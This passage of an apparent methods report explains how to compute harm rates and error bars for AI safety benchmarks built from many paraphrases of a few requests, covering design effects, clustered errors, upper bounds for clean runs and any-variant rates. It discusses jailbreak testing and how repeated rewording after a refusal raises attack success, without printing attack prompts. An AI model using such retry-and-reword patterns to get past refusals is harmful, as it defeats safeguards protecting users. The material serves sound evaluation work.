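$$S=\frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The overall grade pools the responses from all hazard categories, while the grade for each hazard uses only the prompts for that hazard. The formula has no weight for families or categories, so a hazard with twice as many prompts counts twice as much in the overall grade.

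Most grades depend on the ratio between a system's score and that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the middle grade, Good. Dividing by a reference cancels the effect of unequal family sizes only if both systems' rates shift by the same factor. If model B in the ten-request example were the reference, model A would grade below Good with pooled rates, at a ratio of 22/9, or 2.4, and above Good with equal weights, at a ratio of 4/18, or 0.22.

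MLCommons has also published a draft (version 0.5) of a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It keeps AILuminate's grading method and reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and under attack. This gap isolates the effect of the attacks only if requests have the same weights in both conditions. Suppose the ten variants in the two-request example from the start of the report are attacks that work no better than plain wording. With one normal prompt per request, the expected harm rate is 37.5 percent, but the pooled rate over the attacks is 60 percent, so there appears to be a gap of 22.5 points. Using the same number of attacks per request, or weighting families equally, would remove this false gap.

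The same information would help readers of system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. If a card gives a percentage of harmful answers on a set with several wordings per request but doesn't state the weights, readers can't tell which of the averages in this section it is.

Medical researchers have begun to ask for such statements. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for trials that randomise whole clusters, treats the weighting of individuals and clusters as part of defining what a trial measures. But *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, a review of published trials, found that 51 percent used methods that are unbiased only if cluster size is uninformative, and just one of those trials checked its result with a method that does not need this assumption. Only three trials in the review reported the size of every cluster. Eleven used methods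 that can estimate either average, and none clearly stated which one was intended.

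## How much evidence paraphrases add

A tester who sends a model 100 variants of ten requests gets 100 verdicts, but they concern only ten requests. If the model refuses a plain request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse a politer wording too, so the second verdict adds little evidence. More variants show in more detail how the model handles those ten requests, but not how it would handle an eleventh. Error bars calculated as if all 100 verdicts were independent are therefore usually too short, whatever weights the tester uses.

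### Measuring how alike variants are

The intra-family correlation ρ puts a number on this repetition. Let $p$ be the overall harm rate, and let $p_2$ be the chance that two different variants, picked at random from the same family, both draw harmful answers. Then

$$\rho=\frac{p_2-p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

If two variants of the same request were no more likely to share an outcome than variants of different requests, the probability $p_2$ that both draw harm would be $p^2$, and ρ would be 0. If all variants of a request always had the same outcome, $p_2$ would equal $p$, and ρ would be 1. With a harm rate $p$ of 20 percent and a $p_2$ of 12 percent, ρ is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. A harmful answer to one variant then raises the chance of harm on another variant of the same request from 20 to 60 percent.

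A tester can estimate ρ from the verdicts by counting pairs. Suppose ten requests have ten variants each. Two families have eight harmful answers, two have two, and six have none, so the harm rate is 20 percent. The families contain 450 pairs of variants, and in 58 of those pairs (12.9 percent) both answers are harmful. This gives a ρ of 0.56. The estimate is slightly low because $p$ comes from the same ten families. The usual estimator corrects for this by comparing the variation between families with the variation inside them:

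$$\hat\rho=\frac{B-W}{B+(m-1)W},\qquad B=\frac{m}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(h_i-p)^2,\qquad W=\frac{m}{K(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}h_i(1-h_i).$$

Here $K$ is the number of families, $m$ is the size of each family and $h_i$ is the harm rate of family $i$. In the example, $B$ is 1.067 and $W$ is 0.071, so ρ is 0.58. If the families differ in size, an adjusted average size replaces $m$.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a mixed-effects model to split the variance of the scores into a part due to the cluster, a part due to the individual question, and a remainder. The cluster's share of the total variance gives another estimate of ρ.

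Mandujano Reyes warns that when clustering is weak and scores are yes-or-no, the software may report a cluster variance of exactly zero, which can be mistaken for proof of independence. The paper also warns that models built on log-odds give the correlation on the log-odds scale, which is larger than the correlation between the verdicts themselves. In one simulation with 8 to 16 questions per cluster, a correlation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale made the true standard error about 1.6 times the naive one. With a ρ of 0.5 between the verdicts, it would have been about 2.6 times the naive one.

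### The design effect and effective sample size

The *design effect* is the factor by which families multiply the variance of an average. For $n$ prompts in families of equal size $m$, it is

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}.$$

The *effective sample size* $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. Even a small ρ reduces it substantially when families are large. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25, so 100 prompts have an effective sample size of about 53 in the first case and 29 in the second. In the example with a ρ of 0.58, the design effect is 6.25 and the 100 prompts have an effective sample size of 16. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it rises from 4 percentage points to 10.

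Paraphrases of a single request provide at most as much evidence as 1/ρ independent prompts, the same limit as for the correlation-based weights. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on solving related problems together, derives this limit from the same formula. At ρ = 0.5, three paraphrases are equivalent to 1.5 independent prompts, and 19 are equivalent to 1.9. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of correlated judgments a study needs, which becomes infinite when the study needs the equivalent of 1/ρ independent judgments.

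Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, describes an extreme case from medical triage, an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. The project's acceptance check counts distinct sentences and returns no verdict on this set. Bayizere counts 446 rewordings of one sentence as a single observation, which amounts to setting ρ to 1. That is probably too strict, since a model in the same project changed its answer on 31.5 percent of inputs when only the capitalisation changed. But even at a ρ of 0.5, the nine sentences would provide no more evidence than 18 independent ones, however many times they were reworded, so withholding a verdict was still sensible.

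For families of unequal size, the design effect of the pooled rate is

$$D=1+\left(\frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i m_i}-1\right)\rho.$$

The fraction is the average size of the family that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to. It exceeds the plain mean because large families hold more prompts. In the ten-request example, one family has 55 prompts and the other nine have five each, so the plain mean is 10 but the fraction is 32.5. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 4.15, whereas the plain mean would give 1.9. At ρ = 1, the design effect is 32.5, so the pooled rate is based on only about 3.1 effective requests. Weighting the families equally would raise that number to ten.

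Several recent papers have measured ρ in their own data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. It found a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models agree with users, found a ρ of 0.171 among responses to the same prompt. Its 8,830 responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones, and its published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. In both papers, ρ describes repeated answers to the same prompt from several models. A tester of one model needs the ρ among that model's answers to paraphrased variants of a request.

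Rating the same response repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. The correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Counting every paraphrase, response and rating as an independent data point can therefore greatly overstate the evidence. Nadaf, who counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster, estimates that doing so would inflate one effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

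Families do not always matter this much. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined votes from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Users there rarely enter the same prompt twice, and clustering by prompt left the typical error unchanged. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has many paraphrases, with 10,709 prompts made from 1,452 underlying harms. Its main gap was large and recurred across more than a thousand clusters, so it remained after correcting for clustering. The gap was +0.82 when every prompt counted equally and +0.80 when each of 1,410 clusters did, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 0.86.

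### Miller's clustered standard error

A tester can also get the right error bar without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let $y_{ij}$ again be the verdict on variant $j$ of family $i$ (1 for harm, 0 otherwise) and $P$ the pooled rate over all $n$ prompts. Then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j}(y_{ij}-P)(y_{ik}-P).$$

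The added term goes through every pair of variants in the same family. When two verdicts lie on the same side of the average, their product is positive and the error grows. When they lie on opposite sides, it shrinks. Adding up each family's deviations first gives almost exactly the same result with less work:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_j (y_{ij}-P)\Bigr)^2}.$$

In the ten-request example, model A gave harmful answers to 22 of the 55 variants in the large family and to no other variants. The calculation for model A is below.

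1. The pooled rate is 22 percent, so each harmful answer deviates from it by +0.78 and each safe one by −0.22.
2. In the large family, the deviations add up to 22 × 0.78 − 33 × 0.22 = 9.9. In each small family, they add up to 5 × (−0.22) = −1.1.
3. The squares of these sums are 98.01 for the large family and 1.21 for each of the nine small ones, or 108.9 in total.
4. The square root is 10.4, and dividing by 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10.4 percentage points.

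The naive formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.22\times0.78/100}$, or 4.1 percentage points. The 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is 14 to 30 percent with the naive error and 2 to 42 percent with the clustered one. The large family alone accounts for nine tenths of the total in step 3.

The standard error of a request-weighted rate is simpler to calculate because each family contributes one number. It is the standard deviation of the family rates divided by $\sqrt{K}$. Model A's request-weighted rate of 4 percent has a standard error of 4 points.

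Miller calculated naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. The closest case to a family of variants is MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. Refusals of harmful requests may be more or less alike across languages than answers to maths problems.

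The clustered error assumes that the requests are a sample from a wider set. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Abadie and colleagues to show that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the data, and that correlation within groups isn't enough by itself. If a policy bans exactly ten tasks and a tester covers all ten, the only uncertainty is which wordings ended up in each family, and model A's standard error is about 3.6 points. Most safety reports make claims about a whole category of harm, so they need the larger, clustered error.

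### Resampling whole families

The *bootstrap* estimates a result's error by resampling the data. A program draws a new dataset from the observed one, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the recalculated results form the 95 percent confidence interval. The program has to draw whole families, with all their variants, because drawing individual prompts would break up the families and reproduce the naive error.

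Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, used this method when testing whether models protect users from housing scams. They built 15 conversations from each of 20 scenarios, 300 in total, and drew 20 scenarios with replacement 10,000 times. Llama3.1-8B intervened in 24.2 percent of the 240 scam conversations, with an interval of 13.3 to 37.1 percent. If the conversations had been independent, the interval would have been about 19 to 30 percent, less than half as wide.

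GPT-4.1-mini shows the opposite pattern on the same conversations. It intervened in 50.0 percent of them, and its family interval of 44.6 to 55.4 percent is slightly narrower than the 43.7 to 56.3 percent that assuming independence would give. This can happen because every scenario contains the same twelve combinations of scam type and tone. If a model's behaviour depends mostly on scam type, each family contains a similar mix of successes and failures, and ρ falls to zero or below. A ρ estimated on one model is therefore a poor estimate for another, even on identical prompts.

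The bootstrap suits statistics that have no simple error formula. For example, Xu and colleagues report how often a model identifies the right problem when it intervenes, and the number of interventions changes from one draw to the next. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters.

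The bootstrap is less informative when there are few families. In the ten-request example, 35 percent of draws miss the large family and give model A a harm rate of zero. Another 39 percent include it once and give a rate of 22 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 33 percent, but only about four distinct values occur with any frequency, and running more draws doesn't change that.

### Comparing two models on the same families

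When two models answer the same prompts, the tester can analyse the difference between their verdicts on each prompt. Miller recommends this because the same questions are usually hard for different models, so subtracting the verdicts cancels much of the variation. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. For families of paraphrases, the tester can use the same clustered formula, replacing $y_{ij}$ with the difference between the two verdicts.

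*Who Gets Named* argues that a design effect would correct in the wrong direction here, because shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise. They often do, but not when the models are weak on different requests. In the ten-request example, model B gave one harmful answer in each small family and none in the large one, so its pooled rate is 9 percent, 13 points below A's.

| Method | Standard error of the 13-point gap | Gap divided by error |
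|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts, unpaired | 5.0 points | 2.6 |
| Clustered by family, unpaired | 11.7 points | 1.1 |
| Clustered by family, paired | 15.7 points | 0.8 |

The usual threshold for statistical significance is a ratio of about 2, so the difference is significant under the naive method but not under the family methods. Pairing increases the standard error here because A does worse where B does better. Working from the differences is still the right choice because it accounts for this relationship, whether that raises or lowers the standard error.

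The family bootstrap compares two models in the same way. Each draw picks families and keeps both models' results for them, as Xu and colleagues did.

Leaderboards also have the problem of making many comparisons at once. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19 percent of the simulations, instead of the intended 5 percent. A standard correction for multiple tests reduced this to 4 percent. On real data from six models and 1,497 exam questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three did after it.

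In the same data, a mixed model with a term for each cluster but none for each question gave an error of 1.57 points for a comparison, close to the unpaired figure. Adding the question term reduced the error to 1.30, so the model needs both. For families of variants, this means recording the individual prompt as well as the base request.

Correlated differences also increase the number of prompts a test needs. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80 percent of the time. This assumes that the difference in their scores on a question has a variance of 1/9, which he describes as reasonable. If the questions came in families of ten and the differences had a ρ of 0.1, the tester would need about 1,840 prompts from 184 requests.

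### When there are few families

Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule that clustered errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent of the time. Model A's error of 10.4 points comes from ten families, one of which dominates, so it may well be too small.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the standard methods on simulated results with known true rates. The CLT, or central limit theorem, says that the average of many independent values follows a bell curve. Standard intervals rely on it, but it is a poor approximation when there are few values. They generated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard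 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. With clustered questions, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true rate too rarely on small datasets, and the bootstrap was no better.

The failure is easiest to see when the answers are all safe or all unsafe. Every deviation from the average is then zero, and so is the standard error. The bootstrap fails in the same way because resampling identical results always gives the same average. In Xu and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B intervened in none of the 240 scam conversations, and its interval is 0.0 to 0.0 percent. Taken literally, that interval means the model could never intervene in a scam of this kind.

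Bowyer and colleagues replace the bell curve with a model of how clustered results arise. In terms of families, with $Y_i$ harmful answers among the $m_i$ variants of family $i$, it is

$$h_i\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\bigr),\qquad Y_i\sim\text{Binomial}(m_i,h_i).$$

$\theta$ is the mean harm rate over all requests that could have been in the test. Each family's true rate $h_i$ comes from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and $d$ controls how closely those rates cluster around $\theta$. The correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + $d$). The total count in each family then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution.

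To fit the model, a program draws thousands of pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from broad starting distributions, called priors. It weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair, then redraws pairs in proportion to those weights. The middle 95 percent of the redrawn $\theta$ values form the interval. This interval stays between 0 and 100 percent and doesn't shrink to a single point when there are no failures. In the clustered simulations, it was the only interval that contained the true rate as often as it should at every size.

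That result makes the Bayesian method look somewhat better than it is, because the simulated data came from the same model and priors that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried data that did not match the priors, and report that the method still generally did no worse than the standard intervals. The prior for $d$ favours strong correlation, with 63 percent of its weight on a ρ above 0.5. With ten families, this choice can noticeably affect the width of the interval, so a tester should try at least one alternative prior. The model also assumes, as most hierarchical models do, that family size is unrelated to harm.

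### When no variant fails

Safety tests often end with no harmful answers at all. The useful figure is then an upper bound, the highest true harm rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time. For $n$ independent prompts, it is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 100 independent prompts, this bound is 3.0 percent. But if the prompts are ten variants of each of ten requests, and all variants of a request produce the same result, there are only ten independent trials and the bound is 26 percent.

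Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model for cases in between. For ten families of ten prompts and a chosen value of ρ, it gives the following bounds. The last column shows the bounds from a shortcut, which puts the effective sample size into the formula for independent prompts.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Beta-binomial upper bound | Bound from the shortcut |
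|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 10% | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

Kaur advises against the shortcut because the effective sample size describes the variance of an average, not the number of real trials. Here the shortcut overstates the bound by up to half. The beta-binomial bound also has a weakness. It depends on ρ, but a test in which no variant fails gives no information about ρ, because there are no failures to cluster. The tester has to take ρ from an earlier model or a similar test, or report the bound for several values. If there is no basis for estimating ρ, the 26 percent figure is the safe choice.

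Kaur's main argument concerns what a clean test can establish. It compares two hypotheses, a high harm rate $p_u$ and an acceptable one $p_s$, and asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between them. The factor is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose the high rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate is half that. If 138 independent prompts produce no failures, the odds of the lower rate against the higher one double. Increasing those odds tenfold takes 458 prompts. With 299 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of passing without a failure. Rarer harms require many more prompts. If the high rate is 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is still half the high rate, doubling the odds takes 13,862.

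Kaur concludes that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, meets all three standards at a harm rate of 1 percent. That conclusion holds only if the prompts are roughly independent. Golchin and Wetter's audit found 207 distinct requests in the set, and the audit by Mazeika and colleagues found 58. If all the variants of a request behave alike, a clean run on AdvBench supports much weaker claims.

| What counts as one trial | Trials | Upper bound | Shift in the odds | Chance that a model with 1% harm passes |
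|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | 520 | 0.57% | 13.7 times | 0.5% |
| Each group at a similarity of 0.9 | 207 | 1.4% | 2.8 times | 12% |
| Each behaviour matched by meaning | 58 | 5.0% | 1.3 times | 56% |

The truth lies somewhere between the first row and the row for the right grouping. Kaur acknowledges the problem in a separate discussion of clustering, and notes that any positive ρ makes a clean result more likely and therefore less informative. Kaur's calculation there uses the mean family size, which understates the design effect when family sizes vary as much as they do in AdvBench.

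### Counting units in published results

Kaur uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, to illustrate why the counting unit matters. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and on four of them the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and users receive responses one at a time.

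The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so the exact rate per response is unknown. If each flagged prompt had between one and five harmful responses and the other prompts had none, the rate is between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. Dividing the four flagged prompts by the 1,640 responses would mix two units and give the lowest of the possible rates. The card also says that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were bad, which Kaur reads as a verbal description of correlation.

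To prevent such confusion, Kaur proposes a reporting template. These are the fields that deal with counting units and dependence.

| Field | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | Prompt, campaign or replication |
| Nominal sample size, $n$ | Exact count of independent trials in that unit |
| Event count, $k$ | Exact count of failures, in the same unit |
| Generations per prompt, $m$ | Exact number |
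| Intra-cluster correlation, ρ | Estimate from the test, or an upper bound |
| Effective sample size | $n/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ |
| Upper confidence bound | Exact 95% bound from $n$ and $k$ |
| Bound adjusted for clustering | From a beta-binomial model or estimating equations |

A campaign (first row) is a series of attempts in which the attacker adapts each prompt to the previous response. Kaur counts the whole series as one trial because 100 probes that build on each other are neither independent nor alike. Another operator would have to start from scratch to provide independent evidence.

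The template doesn't record how paraphrased prompts are grouped. Kaur's text defines $m$ as the mean cluster size, but the template uses $m$ for the number of responses per prompt. A tester who sends 100 prompts that are variants of ten requests, and samples one response to each prompt, would enter $m=1$ and get an effective sample size of 100. Adding the number of base requests and the size of each family to the template would fix this and let readers calculate the design effect for any ρ.

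Current practice falls well short of even the existing template. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described the dependence between trials.

### Splitting a budget between requests and variants

A new request usually adds more evidence than another variant of an existing one but costs more to write, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Let a new request cost $C$ and each of its variants cost $c$, including the model's response and the judge's verdict. With $m$ variants for each of $K$ requests, the total cost is $K(C+mc)$, which has to equal the budget $T$.

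If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single verdict, the variance of the harm rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Replacing $K$ with $T/(C+mc)$ and multiplying out gives

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left[C\rho+c(1-\rho)+c\rho\,m+\frac{C(1-\rho)}{m}\right].$$

The first two terms in the brackets do not depend on $m$. The third grows with $m$, because money spent on variants is no longer available for requests. The fourth shrinks, because each request gets a more precise harm rate. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving $c\rho m=C(1-\rho)/m$ gives the best number of variants:

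$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If a request costs 20 times as much as a variant and ρ is 0.5, the best number of variants per request is $\sqrt{20}$, or between 4 and 5. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 4,200 variants buys under these assumptions.

| Variants per request | Requests | Prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
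| 2 | 191 | 382 | 255 |
| 5 | 168 | 840 | 280 |
| 10 | 140 | 1,400 | 255 |
| 22 | 100 | 2,200 | 191 |
| 100 | 35 | 3,500 | 69 |

The plan with 100 variants per request produces the most prompts but by far the least evidence, about a third as much as 200 requests with one wording each. Using anywhere from two to ten variants per request gives at most 9 percent less evidence than the best number would.

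The best number of variants per request depends on ρ as well as on cost. At the same cost ratio, it is about 13 when ρ is 0.1 and about 2 when ρ is 0.8. A small pilot gives a usable estimate of ρ if it runs a few variants of many requests. If it instead runs many variants of a few requests, the estimate mostly reflects the peculiarities of those requests. Miller similarly advises drawing whole clusters when estimating variances from part of a test set.

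Even when variants are very cheap, large families can add little more evidence than small ones. Bayizere's generator produced 7,700 rows per second, while the project needed clinicians to write its source sentences. If a request cost 10,000 times as much as a variant, the formula would give 100 variants per request at a ρ of 0.5. Those 100 variants would be worth 1.98 independent prompts, compared with 1.82 for ten variants. In practice the cost ratio is rarely so high, because each variant also needs a model response and a judge's verdict.

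Testers can also spend their budget on sampling several responses to the same wording. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100 percent, taking two responses per question cuts the variance by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. Taking more can never cut it by more than two thirds. When Zhou and colleagues repeated prompts at the least random setting, the verdicts never changed. In such a case, further responses to the same wording add nothing, but a new wording could still produce a different verdict.

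The formula gives the best design for estimating an average. A developer who wants a reliable harm rate for each request needs more variants than that design includes, and so does a tester searching for any wording that elicits a harmful response.

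## Rates that count a request as failed if any variant fails

The *any-variant rate* is the share of base requests for which at least one tested variant drew a harmful answer. It describes how exposed a model is to someone who rewords a request after a refusal and tries again. A person who wants a phishing email, for example, needs only one of those attempts to succeed. An average over variants instead describes how the model responds to typical wordings of a request.

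In the ten-request example, model A gave harmful answers to variants of only one request, so its any-variant rate is 10 percent. Model B gave one harmful answer to each of nine requests, so its rate is 90 percent. The request-weighted rates, 4 and 18 percent, are much closer together.

### How the rate grows with the number of tries

Every request gets one vote, so a request with 55 variants cannot outweigh the others. But family size still matters, because each extra variant is another chance to fail. If every variant has the same chance $p$ of drawing a harmful answer and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ variants does so is

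$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each variant independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, a request has a 19 percent chance of being counted as failed with two variants and an 88 percent chance with 20. Two requests with the same failure rate per wording can therefore get very different results because a tester wrote more paraphrases of one.

Variants of the same request tend to fail together, which slows the growth. The table uses the beta model of family harm rates with a mean of 10 percent.

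| Variants per request | Any-variant rate, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 67% | 31% |

At a high ρ, most harmful answers come from a few requests that fail in nearly every wording, so testing more variants mostly adds failures to requests already counted as failed. The any-variant rate therefore depends both on how many answers are harmful and on how those answers are spread across requests.

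Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect without changing the wording. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 13B Chat, under each of 49 sampling settings. The share of single responses judged harmful stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature. More random sampling made a harmful response less likely on many prompts, but on others it raised the chance from practically zero to slightly above zero. If each response has a 3 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 is 78 percent.

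One attack method can look more successful than another just because it had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an unequal comparison in which a method with 392 responses per request scored 89 percent and one with a single response scored 31 percent. With 392 tries, even a 1 percent chance per response gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

In one test, Llama 2 7B Chat received 160 plain prompts, with no attack, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83 percent of the prompts drew at least one harmful response. The best attack in an earlier comparison had reached 88 percent on that model, under a different judge. Some of the 160 prompts are barely harmful, so the 83 percent overstates the danger. The result still shows that testers need to compare reworded prompts with the same number of repeats of the original before attributing extra failures to the rewording.

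### Comparing requests at the same number of variants

The remedy for unequal families is to calculate every family's result for the same number of variants, $k$. If $s$ of a family's $n$ variants drew harmful answers, the chance that $k$ of them picked at random include at least one failure is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ variants, and the numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ safe ones. Averaging the result over families gives a fixed-$k$ any-variant rate.

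If a family of 20 variants has three failures and $k$ is 5, there are 15,504 ways to pick five variants, and 6,188 of them avoid all three failures. The family's score is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or 60 percent, whereas the raw any-variant rate would count the family as a full failure.

Researchers who test code-writing models call this formula pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives it as the average over every possible set of $k$ attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies it to repeated jailbreak attempts and shows by simulation that substituting the observed rate for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased estimate. In the worked case, this substitution gives 56 percent instead of 60.

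| Variants per request, $k$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 18% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 54% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 72% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 90% |

At $k=1$ the formula reduces to $s/n$, so the top row is the request-weighted rate. The same model can have very different any-variant rates depending on $k$. If the tester had kept only two random variants of each request, Model B's rate would have averaged 36 percent instead of 90.

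*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula requires independent draws from a single distribution, and objects to its use on the test cases of a single program. Variants that a tester picked by hand, say one in slang and one in Chinese, are not such draws. The result is still correct for the test set, as the chance that $k$ variants drawn at random from the list include a failure, but it does not extend to wordings outside the list. It also assumes that the user picks wordings at random, whereas someone who tries the most promising wording first will succeed sooner.

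A tester who samples several responses to each variant needs a different calculation. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging tools for coding agents, estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ different agents succeeds when each gets one try. Applied to variants with $r$ responses each, of which $c_j$ are harmful for variant $j$, its formula is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{c_j}{r}\right).$$

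Suppose a request has three variants with ten responses each, and the number of harmful responses is zero for the first, two for the second and five for the third. A user who sends each wording once has a 1 − 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent chance of getting a harmful answer. Counting the request as failed if any of the 30 responses is harmful would give a failure rate of 100 percent, which applies to a user who makes 30 tries.

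### When a family has fewer than k variants

The fixed-$k$ formula is undefined for a family with fewer than $k$ variants, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased formula exists in that case. The simplest fix is to lower $k$ to the size of the smallest family. If only a few families are too small, writing more variants for them is better because it keeps the larger $k$. Dropping the small families changes the set of requests, and may remove the worst ones if a generator refused to paraphrase them. Using the raw result for a small family understates its risk, because fewer variants were tested than in the other families.

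Another option is to fit a model to all the families and extrapolate. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions to the success rates of tasks and use it to calculate the any-success rate for any $k$. They tested this on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per task. Using ten attempts per task, they estimated the any-success rate averaged over every $k$ from 1 to 60, with a typical error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for plugging in the observed rates.

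Tironi and colleagues recommend the exact formula when there are at least $k$ attempts, and their model only when there are fewer. Their data are repeated attempts at identically worded maths and science questions, and the model treats those attempts as independent once the task's success rate is known. The estimates can also be imprecise. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, their 95 percent intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

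Long extrapolations depend on the requests that almost never fail. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a single beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and shows that for a large number of tries $N$ the any-success rate is about

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The distance from 100 percent shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$. In the ρ = 0.5 column of the earlier table, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as many tries. In the ρ = 0.1 column, $\alpha$ is 0.9, and it takes about 2.2 times as many. A few variants per request cannot settle which case applies, because a request with a 1 percent harm rate passes five tries 95 percent of the time.

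### Five wordings of 370 requests

The best direct measurement of the any-variant rate comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested every request in the same five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Because every request has the same number of variants, the rate needs no correction for family size. The last column shows the gap between the any-variant rate and the rate for the worst single form, with its 95 percent interval.

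| Model | Mean of five wordings | Worst single wording | Any of five | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 3.3 (1.6 to 5.1) |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 5.4 (3.2 to 7.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4 (3.0 to 7.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 12.9 (9.5 to 15.7) |
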